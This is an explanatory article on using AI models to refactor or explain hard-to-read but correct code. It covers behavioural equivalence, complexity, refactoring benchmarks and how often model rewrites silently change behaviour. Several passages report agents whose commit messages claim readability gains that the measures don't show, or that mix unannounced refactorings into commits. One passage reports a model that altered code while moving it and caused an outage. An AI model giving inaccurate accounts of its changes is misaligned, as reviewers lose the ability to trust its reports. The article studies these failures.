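# Using AI models to refactor or explain correct code that is hard to read

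## Correct code that people cannot read

Opaque code is code that a competent reviewer cannot follow in the time available, whether or not it is correct. Programmers have always written some of it, mostly for speed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, notes that AI models now write a large share of new code. According to *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), coding agents (models that edit and run code on their own) write code faster than any human can review it. AI models might also help people read opaque code. A model can refactor the code, which means changing its structure without changing its behavior, or explain it as it is.

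A one-line Python function is enough to show the difficulty:

```python
def f(x):
    return x and not (x & (x - 1))
```

It tests whether an integer is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), but few people who haven't seen the trick could say why it works. The operator `&` lines up two numbers in binary and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1. Subtracting 1 from a positive number turns its lowest 1 into a 0, turns every 0 below that into a 1, and leaves the higher digits alone. So `x & (x - 1)` is x with its lowest 1 removed. A power of two has exactly one 1 in binary, so removing it leaves 0.

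When x is 8, the binary forms of x and x - 1 are 1000 and 0111. They share no 1, so the result is 0, and `not 0` is True. When x is 6, 110 and 101 share their leading 1, so the result is 100 (which is 4), and `not 4` is False. Zero has no 1 to remove, so without the `x and` at the front, the test would wrongly identify it as a power of two.

A sound and more readable version is:

```python
def is_power_of_two(x):
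    return x > 0 and (x & (x - 1)) == 0
```

Hay (2009) used the same form in C++. A newcomer still needs a sentence about binary digits to understand the trick, but the name gives the purpose and the two conditions are now separate. The first checks that x is positive, and the second checks that removing its lowest 1 bit leaves zero.

### Where opaque code comes from

The original line is a Python version of an entry in *Bit Twiddling Hacks* (Anderson, 1997), a well-known list of C snippets, each meant to save a few machine operations. The evidence that the snippets work is unusually strong. Randal Bryant ran almost all of them through a verification system, and Anderson tested the rest on every possible input on a 32-bit machine. Anderson says that thousands of people have also read the page, but reading seems to have been the weaker check. In 2005 Bryant reported that an earlier version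 of one snippet failed in a single case, the value 1 stored in one bit.

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, routinely produce code that is hard to read. Brumme's *Is power of two* lists the three instructions that the trick compiles to without its guard against zero. They subtract one, combine the result with the original number, and record whether the outcome is zero. Compilation has removed the names and comments that would help a reader. Other code is deliberately hard to read. Software vendors scramble programs to hinder copying, and malware writers do it to avoid detection.

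Unreadable code can also come from a superoptimizer, a program that searches possible instruction sequences for the shortest or fastest one that computes a given function. A search that scores candidates on speed and correctness does not favor readable ones. Crick (2011), in *powers of two*, suggested counting the 1s in a number as a good target for a superoptimizer, and noted that the various methods trade speed against maintainability.

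Something similar is plausibly true of a model whose training rewards it only when its code works. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) observes that benchmarks, too, mainly measure whether code passes its tests, so cryptic code loses no points. It is less clear whether such rewards make models write code that is hard to read. Kadam describes two training mechanisms that could make models' code longer than necessary, but says nobody had directly studied how either one affects code quality.

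There is stronger evidence that models write such code than there is about why they do. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements changed. They measured verbosity (the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns) and what they call structural erosion. For erosion, they weighted each function by the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length in lines, then took the share of total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as code from 473 open-source Python repositories. In one program, a single function had grown to 117 lines, with a branch for each kind of rule chained inside one loop.

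Not all of that code was correct, since the best agent passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints. The figures therefore describe agents' code in general, and apply to correct code only by inference. Length makes the 117-line function hard to read, whereas the power-of-two line is hard to read because it is dense.

### What passing tests leaves open

Readability matters even when code appears to work, because a test only runs the program on a chosen input and compares the outcome with an expected one. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that a failed test can show that a patch is wrong, but passing does not show that it is right.

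The gap is large enough to matter in practice. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, and it counts a model's patch as a solution if the project's tests pass. By September 2026 the leading system solved 97% of it, according to Kadam. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) summarizes an audit of 877 patches that three earlier systems had produced and the benchmark had accepted. Running all the developers' tests, instead of the benchmark's selection, showed that 68 of the patches were wrong. Comparing each patch with the human fix on newly generated inputs revealed differences in 260 patches, 215 of which had passed all the developers' tests.

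However, a patch that differs from the human fix is not necessarily wrong. The auditors examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. For most of the sample, then, it was unclear what the program should do, and more tests would not have settled that.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example of an untested input from the web framework Django. The task concerns `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display, and the tests check only its immediate output. Another function, `urlize()`, processes links downstream and needs a matching change. A patch that omits this change still passes every test, because none of them runs `urlize()`. A reviewer who could follow the code might well ask what else depends on `escape()`.

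Security holes are a special case because an attacker chooses the input that matters. In BaxBench, a benchmark that Kadam cites, exploits succeeded against around half of each model's *correct* server programs. In Kadam's own runs of another benchmark, SusVibes, current frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. Exploits are tests too, and developers should write more of them, but somebody has to think of the exploit first, and reading the code is one of the main ways to do that.

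Tests are least useful when the specification is wrong. Suppose a function accepts only buffer sizes that are powers of two, but its users also need size 0 to mean "no buffer". Whoever overlooked this when writing the requirement will overlook it again when writing the tests, and the function will pass them all. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that as models take over writing code, the hard part becomes saying correctly what the code should do. If so, reviewers need to understand a program well enough to notice when it does the wrong thing.

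### When two programs behave the same

The usual definition of refactoring comes from the programmer Martin Fowler. For Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, it is a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior". Behavior, in this sense, is everything a caller can observe: return values, errors, output, side effects such as a changed file and, where it matters, speed. (A caller is whatever uses the code, usually another piece of code.)

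Taken literally, the definition rules out nearly every change. The Code Whisperer's *what is refactoring* notes that a determined objector can point out that almost any non-trivial change risks altering something observable, if only the running time. The definition therefore needs a contract, which specifies the behavior that callers may rely on and that a rewrite must keep. Two programs are equivalent if they behave the same, in the respects the contract covers, on every input it allows.

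The two versions of the power-of-two test return the same value, True or False, for every positive integer. They also agree on negative integers, where both return False. Python treats integers as if they had infinitely many sign bits, as Khurana (2018) explains in *Clarify documentation for Bitwise binary operation*, so a negative number begins with an unending run of 1s. When x is negative, both x and x − 1 have that run, so `x & (x - 1)` keeps it and is never zero.

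That leaves x = 0. According to the Python documentation, `x and y` returns x itself when x counts as false, as zero does. So `f(0)` returns the number 0, while `is_power_of_two(0)` returns False. The translation into Python introduced this difference. Anderson's C version stores the result in a variable that can hold only true or false.

Whether the two versions are equivalent depends on the function's contract. If callers may use the result only as a condition, as in `if f(n):`, the versions are equivalent because Python treats 0 and False alike there. Even comparing the results directly shows no difference, since `False == 0` is True in Python, where truth values are a kind of integer, as sungchullee explains in *bool subclass int*. The versions are also equivalent if the contract covers only positive integers. But if a caller writes the result to a file, the original can produce "0" where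 the rewrite produces "False", which may break another program that reads the file. If the contract requires a strict True or False, the original was already wrong, so the rewrite is strictly speaking a bug fix rather than a refactoring.

The two versions differ even more when the input isn't an integer. `f(None)` returns None, whereas the readable version stops with an error. Most people would say that nobody should pass None to this function, but they would be relying on an unwritten contract.

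The same problem is harder to find in larger programs. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sets 60 rewriting tasks in which whatever callers see, such as function signatures, return types and command-line options, must stay the same, while algorithms, data structures and sometimes even the programming language can change. Because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, it runs the old and new code on the same inputs and compares return values, errors, output streams and exit codes. It checks speed separately. The rewrites were meant to make the code faster, but 208 of the 774 submissions that passed the functional checks ran measurably slower than the code they replaced.

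### What simplification can remove

Code can be hard to read because it is badly written or because the problem it solves is hard. The standard way to distinguish the two comes from the computer scientist Frederick Brooks. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) separates essential complexity, which comes from the problem and remains in any correct solution, from accidental complexity, which comes from how a solution is written. High-level programming languages are a major example of removing accidental complexity. They freed programmers from thinking about registers, bits and disk channels, none of which had been part of the problem they were trying to solve.

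According to Brooks, much essential complexity is arbitrary. Software has to fit other systems and human institutions, each with its own conventions, and redesigning the software alone cannot remove the complexity this creates. For example, a payroll program has to implement the tax rules, however well it is written.

Simplification can therefore remove only accidental complexity, which limits what any rewrite can achieve. If a share *a* of the difficulty is accidental, removing all of it reduces the total by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Brooks applied this arithmetic to the effort of building software and doubted that nine-tenths of the work was accidental, as a tenfold gain would require. The share may be much higher or lower for a particular piece of code.

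The bit trick in the power-of-two function is accidental complexity. Exploring Binary's *Ten Ways to Check if an Integer Is a Power Of Two* compares ten equivalent C functions for this test, and the first just keeps dividing by two, as a person would with pencil and paper. The handling of zero is essential, because every version has to return something for it. Brooks warned that descriptions of software that leave out its complexity often leave out its essence. For example, "checks for powers of two" is short and clear, but it omits zero, the one input on which the two versions differ.

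Measuring the two kinds separately has proved difficult. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had one model apply the same sixty change requests to a web application under two architectures and five sets of instructions, with ten runs of each combination. On four measures, the complexity of the finished program varied by only 7% to 20%, while its arrangement (for example, how much of it was concentrated in a few places) varied much more in one of the architectures. The totals were steady partly because every run of a given architecture started from the same code. The complexity that the sixty changes *added* varied by 21% to 29%, so the result is weaker support for a fixed essential core than it first appears. Sagenschneider also works on one of the two frameworks tested.

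A bigger problem is that the total may stay steady across runs without being essential, since a single model may repeat the same bad habits each time. Orlanski and colleagues found that asking for better code reduced initial verbosity and erosion by up to a third, so at least that much was probably accidental. Finding a simpler equivalent program shows that the extra difficulty was accidental, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it was essential.

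### Rewriting and explaining fail differently

A rewrite replaces the original code, so an error in the rewrite becomes a bug. Conventional refactoring tools also make such errors, even on very small programs. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (Gheyi, Ribeiro and Oliveira, 2025) describes a case from Eclipse, a widely used Java editor. A method in a class B calls `super.k()`, which runs the version of `k` in B's parent class and returns 10. Eclipse's automated refactoring moves the method down into C, a child of B, without changing the call. The call now runs B's version of `k`, which returns 20. The program still compiles and looks tidy, but it prints a different number.

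An explanation is text about code, such as a summary, comment or walkthrough, that is not itself executed. An error in it doesn't change the program, but it gives the reviewer a false belief. An explanation is faithful if its claims are true of what the code does, not only of what the code seems meant to do. "Returns True for powers of two and False for every other integer" describes the evident purpose of `f`, but it is not faithful, because `f(0)` returns the number 0. This doesn't affect the program's users today, but a programmer who believes the sentence might later write `if f(n) is False: reject(n)`. That check lets zero through, because the number 0 is not the object False.

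A model can also give a wrong explanation for a correct verdict. Gheyi and colleagues asked eight language models whether given refactorings were faulty, and found that some answers correctly identified a faulty refactoring but gave an inaccurate reason. They counted those answers as failures, which seems right, since a programmer who relied on the stated reason would try to fix the wrong thing.

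Errors in a rewrite are also easier to catch than errors in an explanation. A reviewer can run the rewrite and the original on the same inputs and compare the results. To check an explanation, which can't be run, the reviewer must first turn its claims into predictions about particular inputs, such as that `f(0)` is False.

Whether a readable version counts as a refactoring or an explanation depends partly on how the team uses it. A team can keep the fast, cryptic function in its product and file the readable version next to it as documentation. The readable version then serves as an explanation, and a mistake in it misleads people without breaking the product. Because it is code, the team can still run it and compare its results with the original's at any time.

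## How models rewrite code for readers

A model can rewrite a function as small as the power-of-two test in a single response. Longer code needs a procedure, usually a loop of choosing a piece of code, recording what it does now, picking one kind of change, making that change, and checking that the behavior is the same. The steps are small so that if a check fails, it is clear which change caused the failure.

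The first choice is how much code to rewrite at once. Changes to a single function are easy to check, but a model given only one file can't detect that another file duplicates its code. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line programming tool, has a command for each scale of work. `/simplify` cleans up recent changes. `/batch` divides a large job into 5 to 30 independent units and, once the user approves the plan, starts a separate agent on each. Every agent makes its change in its own copy of the code and runs the tests.

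A project's tests record only part of its present behavior. Where tests are missing, a model can run the code on a range of inputs and save the results, including any that look wrong, because the aim at this stage is to preserve the code's behavior. Tests can also pass on one run and fail on the next. When Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a refactoring benchmark in *CODETASTE*, they allowed for this by running each project's tests five times before a human refactoring and five times after it. A model's version had to pass at least as many tests as the worst of those ten runs, and fail no more.

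### Which changes disturb the most

Suppose a model has to rewrite this Python function:

```python
def p(a):
    r = {}
    for t in a:
        if t[1] > 0:
            if t[0] in r:
                r[t[0]] += t[1]
            else:
                r[t[0]] = t[1]
    return r
```

It takes a list of records such as `("Ana", 20)`, ignores amounts that aren't positive, and returns each customer's total. A typical clean-up might produce this:

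```python
from collections import defaultdict

def total_paid(payments):
    """Add up each customer's positive payments."""
    totals = defaultdict(int)
    for customer, amount in payments:
        if amount <= 0:
            continue
        totals[customer] += amount
    return totals
```

The second version is much easier to follow and returns the same totals on ordinary input, but it differs from the first in several ways that could break code that calls it. Such differences can come from the common transformations described below, roughly in order of how much they can change the code's behavior.

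Adding **comments** is the least disruptive change, since Python doesn't execute them. They can still become false when a later step changes the code they describe, so a model that starts with comments has to reread them at the end.

**Renaming** a local variable is harmless if every use of it changes too. Renaming a function breaks any caller that the model fails to update, and renaming its parameter breaks a caller that writes `p(a=records)`. Naming a record's fields with `for customer, amount in payments` can also break working code, because the line raises an error if a record has a third field, such as a date, that the original code ignored. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification that captures part of this difference in risk. Renaming a local variable is a low-level change because code outside the function can't refer to it. Renaming a method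 is a high-level change because it alters a signature, the part of the code that callers refer to. Medium-level changes alter both a signature and the code inside.

**Extracting a function** means moving a block of code into a separate function, which can change what runs and when. One example in Remote OpenClaw's *Code Simplifier*, a set of instructions for a simplifying agent, turns a chain of JavaScript conditions into a function with the arguments `isLoading`, `hasError` and `isComplete`. If those are stored values, the two versions are equivalent. But if checking for errors required a server query, the original would send it only after loading had finished, while the new version would send it every time. This is because JavaScript evaluates all of a function's arguments before calling it.

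**Flattening control flow** replaces nested conditions with early exits, which usually means reversing a condition. Here `if amount > 0` became `if amount <= 0: continue`. The two conditions are opposites for every ordinary number, but not for NaN ("not a number"), which data tools often use for a missing entry. Both comparisons are false for NaN, so the original skips the payment and the rewrite adds it. The customer's total then becomes NaN. Writing `if not amount > 0` would have kept the original behavior.

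**Removing dead code** is safe if nothing uses the code, but that is hard to show. A program outside the project may call a function, or the project may assemble the function's name from text while running. If the model removes code that is still in use, the program loses that behavior, and tests that never ran the code won't fail.

**Replacing the algorithm** or the data structure can change almost anything, including speed, rounding and the order of results, and it leaves little of the original to compare line by line. Even the small replacement in the example changes what happens when a caller looks up a missing customer. The original returns an ordinary dictionary, which raises an error, while a `defaultdict` returns 0 and adds the customer. Comparing the two results with `==` would not reveal this, because Python treats the two dictionaries as equal when their contents match.

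The order is only a rule of thumb, since a careless rename of a widely used function can do more damage than a careful replacement of a sorting routine. Still, it makes sense to start with the safest changes, because good names help both the reviewer and the model understand the code before anyone attempts the riskier ones.

### What simplifying agents are told to do

Several AI developers publish agents for this work. Anthropic's *Code Simplifier*, which users have installed more than 346,000 times, is meant to reduce nesting, remove redundancy and improve names in recently modified code while preserving all behavior. Sawers reports in *Anthropic open-sources its internal code-simplifier agent* that the Claude Code team uses the agent and that anyone can read and change its instructions.

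Remote OpenClaw hosts an adapted version of those instructions. It tells the model to choose explicit code over compact code, but to avoid simplifying too far, for instance by removing helpful abstractions or putting too many jobs into one function. In one example, a single line that filters a list, doubles the remaining values and adds them up becomes three lines with a named result for each step. Whether that is an improvement depends on the reader, since many JavaScript programmers would find the single line clear.

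The adapted instructions are much vaguer about checking. Under them, the model must ensure that functionality "remains unchanged", but there is no mention of running a test. Anthropic's `/simplify` command for Claude Code starts four review agents in parallel, which look for existing code to reuse, needless complexity, inefficiency and changes at the wrong level of abstraction. It then applies the fixes. According to the documentation, this review doesn't look for bugs, and users should run a separate command for that. Nous Research's *Simplify Code*, which is modeled on `/simplify`, also uses four parallel reviewers.

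The coding tool for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, has stricter instructions. The agent should prefer local, low-risk fixes that are easy to test, skip anything uncertain, remove code only after searching the whole repository for callers, and run the relevant tests afterwards. These instructions are sensible for everyday cleanup, but an agent that followed them would probably leave alone the code that is hardest to read.

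### Following a plan and making one

Three benchmarks from 2026 test agents on larger refactorings in real open-source projects. Besides CodeTaste, they are SWE-Bench ProMax, which Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench ProMax*, built from recent refactorings in seven programming languages, and the refactoring part of a suite that Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, describe. Their scores measure different things:

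| Benchmark | Tasks | Size of the reference change | What earns credit | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTaste, detailed instructions | 100 | 91.5 files and 2,605 lines on average | Share of the intended code patterns, if the tests pass | 69.6% (GPT-5.2) |
| CodeTaste, focus area only | The same 100 | The same | The same | 7.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 170 | 11.5 files and 262 lines on average | Passing every test | 41.2% (GPT-5.2) |
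| SWE Atlas, refactoring | 70 | 35 to 2,073 lines | Passing the tests and every mandatory quality criterion | 48.6% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

CodeTaste's score needs some explanation. For each human refactoring, a model wrote about 81 search rules on average. Some describe code patterns that the change should introduce, and most describe patterns that it should remove. The score, which Thillen and colleagues call alignment, is

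alignment = P × (rules satisfied ÷ all rules),

where P is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. An agent that satisfies 72 of 81 rules scores 89%, or nothing if it breaks the program.

With detailed instructions, which averaged 1,921 characters, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept the tests passing on 76% of tasks. Its alignment score, which gives no credit when the tests fail, was 69.6%. This means it satisfied about 92% of the rules on the tasks that passed, so most of its lost points came from tasks where the tests failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% of the rules overall but kept the tests passing on only 43% of tasks, for an alignment score of 32.1%. It tended to run search-and-replace commands across the whole project, while GPT-5.2 made individual edits. Sonnet 4.5 also ran the tests more often than GPT-5.2, but that didn't make up for the difference.

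The other version of each task gave only a focus area, in 38 characters on average, and left the agent to decide what to change. GPT-5.2's alignment fell to 7.9%, which was still the highest of any agent. Asking it to write a plan first raised the figure to 15.1%. It reached 20.6% when it wrote several plans and a judge with access to the human solution picked the closest one. Some agents focused on a detail such as a typo in a class name. Others added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements.

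These low scores probably understate what the agents achieved. The rules describe one team's choices, and Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that a different but equally good refactoring could satisfy few of them. The drop still matters for opaque code, because writing 1,921 characters of instructions for restructuring a program requires understanding it fairly well. A reviewer who can't follow the code would give instructions closer to the 38-character ones. Asking for several plans and choosing among them seems a reasonable compromise, though the reviewer would have to choose without the answer that the judge had.

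GPT-5.2 did worse on SWE-Bench ProMax than on CodeTaste's detailed tasks, although ProMax's changes were about a tenth of the size. This is probably partly because scoring is all-or-nothing, so one forgotten file can make a test fail and lose the whole task. Shi and colleagues found that unfinished work was the main failure. About 20 files or fewer were changed in 90% of the human refactorings, compared with about 10 or fewer in 90% of the attempts by the two agents they examined. The agents often edited the central files correctly but missed places that called the changed code, or configuration files that referred to it. The software around the model also matters, since GPT-5.2 solved 21.8% of tasks with a minimal set of tools and 41.2% with a fuller one.

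A half-finished refactoring can be harder to read than the original, because the reader has to understand two ways of doing the same thing. SWE Atlas checks for this by having a second model grade each solution against criteria such as whether the agent removed the old definitions. On tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. One task, from the load-testing tool k6, was to replace a two-step process with a single method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left both old ones in place, along with the variables that supported them. The new method also reran the code on repeated calls instead of returning the saved result.

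Scores on SWE Atlas fell as the required change grew, but rose slightly for changes above 571 lines. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the rise to mass renames, which are long but mechanical. The number of changed lines is therefore at best a rough guide to difficulty, which also depends on the kind of transformation.

The newest model in the papers on these benchmarks is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. On a sample of 30 SWE Atlas refactoring tasks, each Claude Opus release from August 2025 to April 2026 did better than the one before, so current agents very likely score higher. It is less clear whether they have improved as much at finding what to restructure as at carrying out the restructuring.

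### Whether the result is easier to read

Even a complete and correct refactoring doesn't necessarily help a reader. Horikawa and colleagues studied what agents do outside benchmarks and found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits (saved sets of changes) to open-source Java projects. They measured quality before and after the 3,907 commits whose messages stated an intention to refactor. Medium-level changes shortened classes by a median of about 15 lines. They also counted "smells", which are patterns such as overlong methods that a checking tool treats as signs of poor design. The median change in the number of smells was zero.

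Some of the larger gains may be smaller than they appear. Splitting off a subclass shortened the original class by a median of 87.5 lines, but much of that code moves to the new class, and the measurements don't cover the whole project. On the other hand, the measures don't capture improvements in naming, and renaming variables was the agents' most common refactoring. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits, so the results mostly reflect one product.

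For a reviewer, a more important finding from the same data is that more than a third of the refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. Someone reading such a commit has to work out which edits are meant to change the program's behavior. Horikawa and colleagues recommend making agents put refactorings and behavior changes in separate commits, which seems like an easy improvement.

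In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) measured 403 commits that AI agents made to Python projects, chosen because the agents promised readability, clarity or something similar in the commit messages. The number of independent paths through the code rose in 42.7% of the commits and fell in 9.7%. The number of lines rose in 71.5%. The Maintainability Index, which combines length, paths and counts of operators and operands, got worse in 56.1%. These results are a little surprising, because the researchers sorted a sample of 231 commits by purpose and found that 42.4% were meant to deal with long or complex logic.

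However, these measures are weak evidence about readability, so worse scores don't show that the code became harder to read. The readable version of the power-of-two test has more operators and operands than the cryptic one, so it does worse on that part of the index. Some of the commits may also have contained unrelated changes, and neither study tested whether people understood the code better afterwards. Still, given the scores, a commit message that mentions improving readability is weak evidence that the code became simpler.

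Another approach uses a static analyzer, a program that inspects code without running it, to give the model a specific list of problems to fix. After the model fixes them, the analyzer runs again. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), this reduced the frequency of readability problems from 84–87% to 11–33%. However, the analyzer's rules cover a narrow part of readability, such as naming style, long lines and spaces at the end of a line, and the model's fixes introduced new violations of all three. *Code readability assessment and improvement* (Dantas and Maia, 2026), which used 77 readability rules from the analyzer SonarLint, also found that combining an analyzer's recommendations with a model's rewrites reduced readability issues.

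In both cases the same tool flagged the faults and scored the result, so the improvement shows mainly that models can follow the tool's advice. This is useful for removing clutter, but a dense bit trick with tidy spacing and acceptable names would pass unchanged.

### Restoring obfuscated programs

Most of these studies began with ordinary code, but deobfuscation experiments use code that was deliberately made hard to read. Researchers scramble a readable program with a tool and ask a model to restore it, which has the advantage that they can compare the result with the original. The tool adds only accidental complexity, so a perfect rewrite could remove all of it.

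*JsDeObsBench* (2025) tests how well models deobfuscate JavaScript, which means rewriting deliberately obscured code so that people can read it. It measures readability by how much the model reduces the code's complexity and how similar the output is to the original program. It also compares models with conventional deobfuscators and tests the models on malicious programs. The test programs are short, averaging 468 characters after one transformation that compacts the code.

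*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) starts from compiled programs, which a decompiler has turned back into C-like pseudocode. One of its obfuscations, bogus control flow, adds branches that never run behind conditions whose outcome is fixed. For example, x(x + 1) is always even for an integer x, so code that runs only when it is odd is dead, but a reader has to notice that. Another, instruction substitution, replaces simple operations with longer equivalents, such as a − (−b) for a + b. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from 2024, were:

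| Measure | Bogus control flow, before and after | Instruction substitution, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical score (higher is better) | 33.2% → 49.4% | 87.0% → 85.3% |
| Semantic preservation (higher is better) | 71.0% → 73.3% | 86.2% → 86.3% |
| First readability score (lower is better) | 5.70 → 5.63 | 5.62 → 5.57 |
| Second readability score (lower is better) | 195,900 → 116,000 | 95,600 → 84,900 |

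The model helped most where there was the most to remove. On bogus control flow, it cut the second readability score by 41% but barely changed the first. On instruction substitution, it slightly lowered the lexical score, which was already high for the scrambled code. The semantic score can't be a simple rate of preserved behavior, because obfuscation is supposed to preserve behavior and the scrambled code scored only 71.0% before the model rewrote it. The model's score of 73.3% therefore doesn't mean that it broke a quarter of the programs.

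Success at deobfuscation may not carry over fully to other opaque code. An obfuscated program once had a readable form, and models have seen a lot of code like that original, but code from a superoptimizer may never have had a readable form. A model also has to guess the names lost in compilation. If it names a retry counter `timeout`, the program will behave as before, but the reader will misunderstand it.

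## How simplification introduces bugs

A model asked to make the power-of-two function easier to read might produce this:

```python
def is_power_of_two(x):
    return bin(x).count("1") == 1
```

Python's `bin` turns an integer into binary text, so this version counts the 1s and checks that there is exactly one. Many programmers would find it clearer than the bit trick, and every power of two does have exactly one 1 in binary. It agrees with the original on 0, 6 and 8 (treating 0 and False as the same answer), but for −8 it returns True, while the original returns False.

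The difference comes from how Python represents negative numbers. `bin(-8)` returns `-0b1000`, a minus sign followed by the binary form of 8, which contains a single 1, so the rewrite accepts −8. The original rejects it because `&` treats negative integers as starting with an endless run of 1s. The two versions disagree only when the input is −1, −2, −4, −8 or the negative of any other power of two. That is just ten of the 2,001 integers from −1,000 to 1,000, so a careful tester could try −3, −5 and −6 and see the right answer each time.

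If the contract covers only positive integers, the rewrite is fine. But suppose the function checks a buffer size from another function, which returns −1 when it fails. The original rejects −1, but the rewrite accepts it as a valid size.

### How often rewrites change behavior

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often models make errors like this one. They gave six models 364 short Python programs from three collections of programming exercises and asked for a simpler version and a faster version of each. The models were instructed to return a program unchanged if they couldn't rewrite it safely.

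This produced 4,368 rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer discarded those that failed to compile or timed out, and checked the remaining 3,538 by differential fuzzing, which runs two programs on the same generated inputs and compares the results. They generated 1,000 or 2,000 inputs for each program and counted a rewrite as non-equivalent if even one result differed.

By that standard, 933 of the rewrites (26%) changed the program's behavior. The rate ranged from 19% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 35% for Mistral's Codestral. It averaged about 26% for both simplification and optimization, which is surprising because simplifying usually takes smaller changes. But the gap between the two tasks varied widely between models. On HumanEval, one of the collections, 8.5% of GPT-4o's simplifications changed the behavior, compared with 19.7% of its optimizations. Olmo-3 showed the opposite pattern on APPS, which has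 more complex programs, with rates of 43.9% for simplifications and 28.1% for optimizations.

The exercises came with tests, and 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites passed all of them. Having more tests didn't help much. The tests missed about 22% of the faulty rewrites both in APPS, which has about 21 tests per program, and in MBPP, the third collection, which has three.

These figures are a poor guide to the exact risk of using today's models to make code more readable. Five of the six models dated from 2024 or earlier, so current ones should do better. But the programs were short, and the failure rate rose with complexity, from 22% on HumanEval to 32% on APPS. The simplification prompt also asked for more concise code, which can be harder to read.

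In some of the mismatches, the model may have corrected an error in the original code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) found that 17 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions fail a stricter set of tests. A rewrite that fixes an error isn't strictly a refactoring, but few users would call it a bug.

Models seem to make fewer errors when they are told exactly what to change. In *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to perform particular refactorings, such as renaming a given variable, in real Java files. Experienced developers reviewed the 313 results and found that 22 (7%) changed the code's behavior or contained syntax errors. Relying on human review may explain part of the gap between this 7% and the earlier 26%, since people reading code would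 probably miss a case like −8.

Liu and colleagues also built a tool to avoid these errors. It compares the model's version with the original to identify which standard refactorings the model applied, then has a conventional refactoring engine apply them to the original code. The tool reproduced 94.3% of the refactorings and none of the bugs. However, refactoring engines have bugs of their own, as the Eclipse example showed, and they support only a fixed list of changes, which doesn't include replacing a bit trick with a clearer algorithm.

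### What goes wrong

In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) had models refactor methods and classes from ten open-source Java projects. They counted a refactoring as a failure if the new code didn't compile or failed a test. One of the researchers then examined 300 failures to find their causes.

| Cause | Share of failures | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood context or invented code | 24.3% | Adding a method that doesn't fit the original |
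| Wrong or inconsistent renaming | 15.3% | Renaming a method but not every call to it |
| New functionality or variables | 13.7% | Doing something the original didn't do |
| Incomplete code | 11.3% | Leaving out a return statement |
| Syntax and structural errors | 9.7% | Leaving a parenthesis open |
| Unhandled edge cases | 9.0% | Giving a wrong result on an unusual input |
| Wrong types | 8.7% | Storing text where a number belongs |
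| Variables out of scope or in conflict | 8.0% | Using a variable outside the block that defines it |

Incomplete code, syntax errors, wrong types and scope errors make up 38% of the failures. The Java compiler catches most of these, so they waste time but rarely reach users. The −8 bug would count as an unhandled edge case, a category that accounts for 9% of the failures. Unhandled edge cases probably make up a larger share of all errors, because the sample contains only errors that the compiler or the tests caught, and tests are especially likely to miss edge cases.

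Running correct lines in a different order can also change behavior. *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods* (2026) describes a rule-based tool that moves statements between methods. In a trial on the Java library Commons CLI, leaving aside compile failures and known limitations of the tool, every change in behavior came from side effects and their order. For example, if two statements add items to the same list, moving one past the other changes the order of the items. The tool leaves these cases to the developer's judgment.

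Moving code carries a further risk when a language model does it. An ordinary editor copies the block exactly, but a model often deletes it in one place and writes it out again in another, so any word can change along the way. Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, describes an outage that began like this. While refactoring, a model moved a block of code to another file and changed a `break` to a `continue`. The first of these commands leaves a loop, and the second skips to its next round. A made-up example shows why that matters:

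```python
while True:
    job, error = next_job()
    if error:
        log(error)
        break
    run(job)
```

The original loop logs an error once and ends. If `break` is replaced with `continue` and the error persists, the loop runs forever, logging the same message each time. In the real case, this infinite loop crashed the system.

An error like this is easy to miss. The line runs only after something else has failed, so ordinary tests may never reach it. A reviewer typically sees the move as deleted lines in one file and added lines in another, and would have to compare them word by word. A commenter on Schneier's post says the tool's developer responded by letting the model copy and paste, which should prevent this kind of error. Schneier thinks such patches can fix this exact failure, but that the larger problem is much harder to solve.

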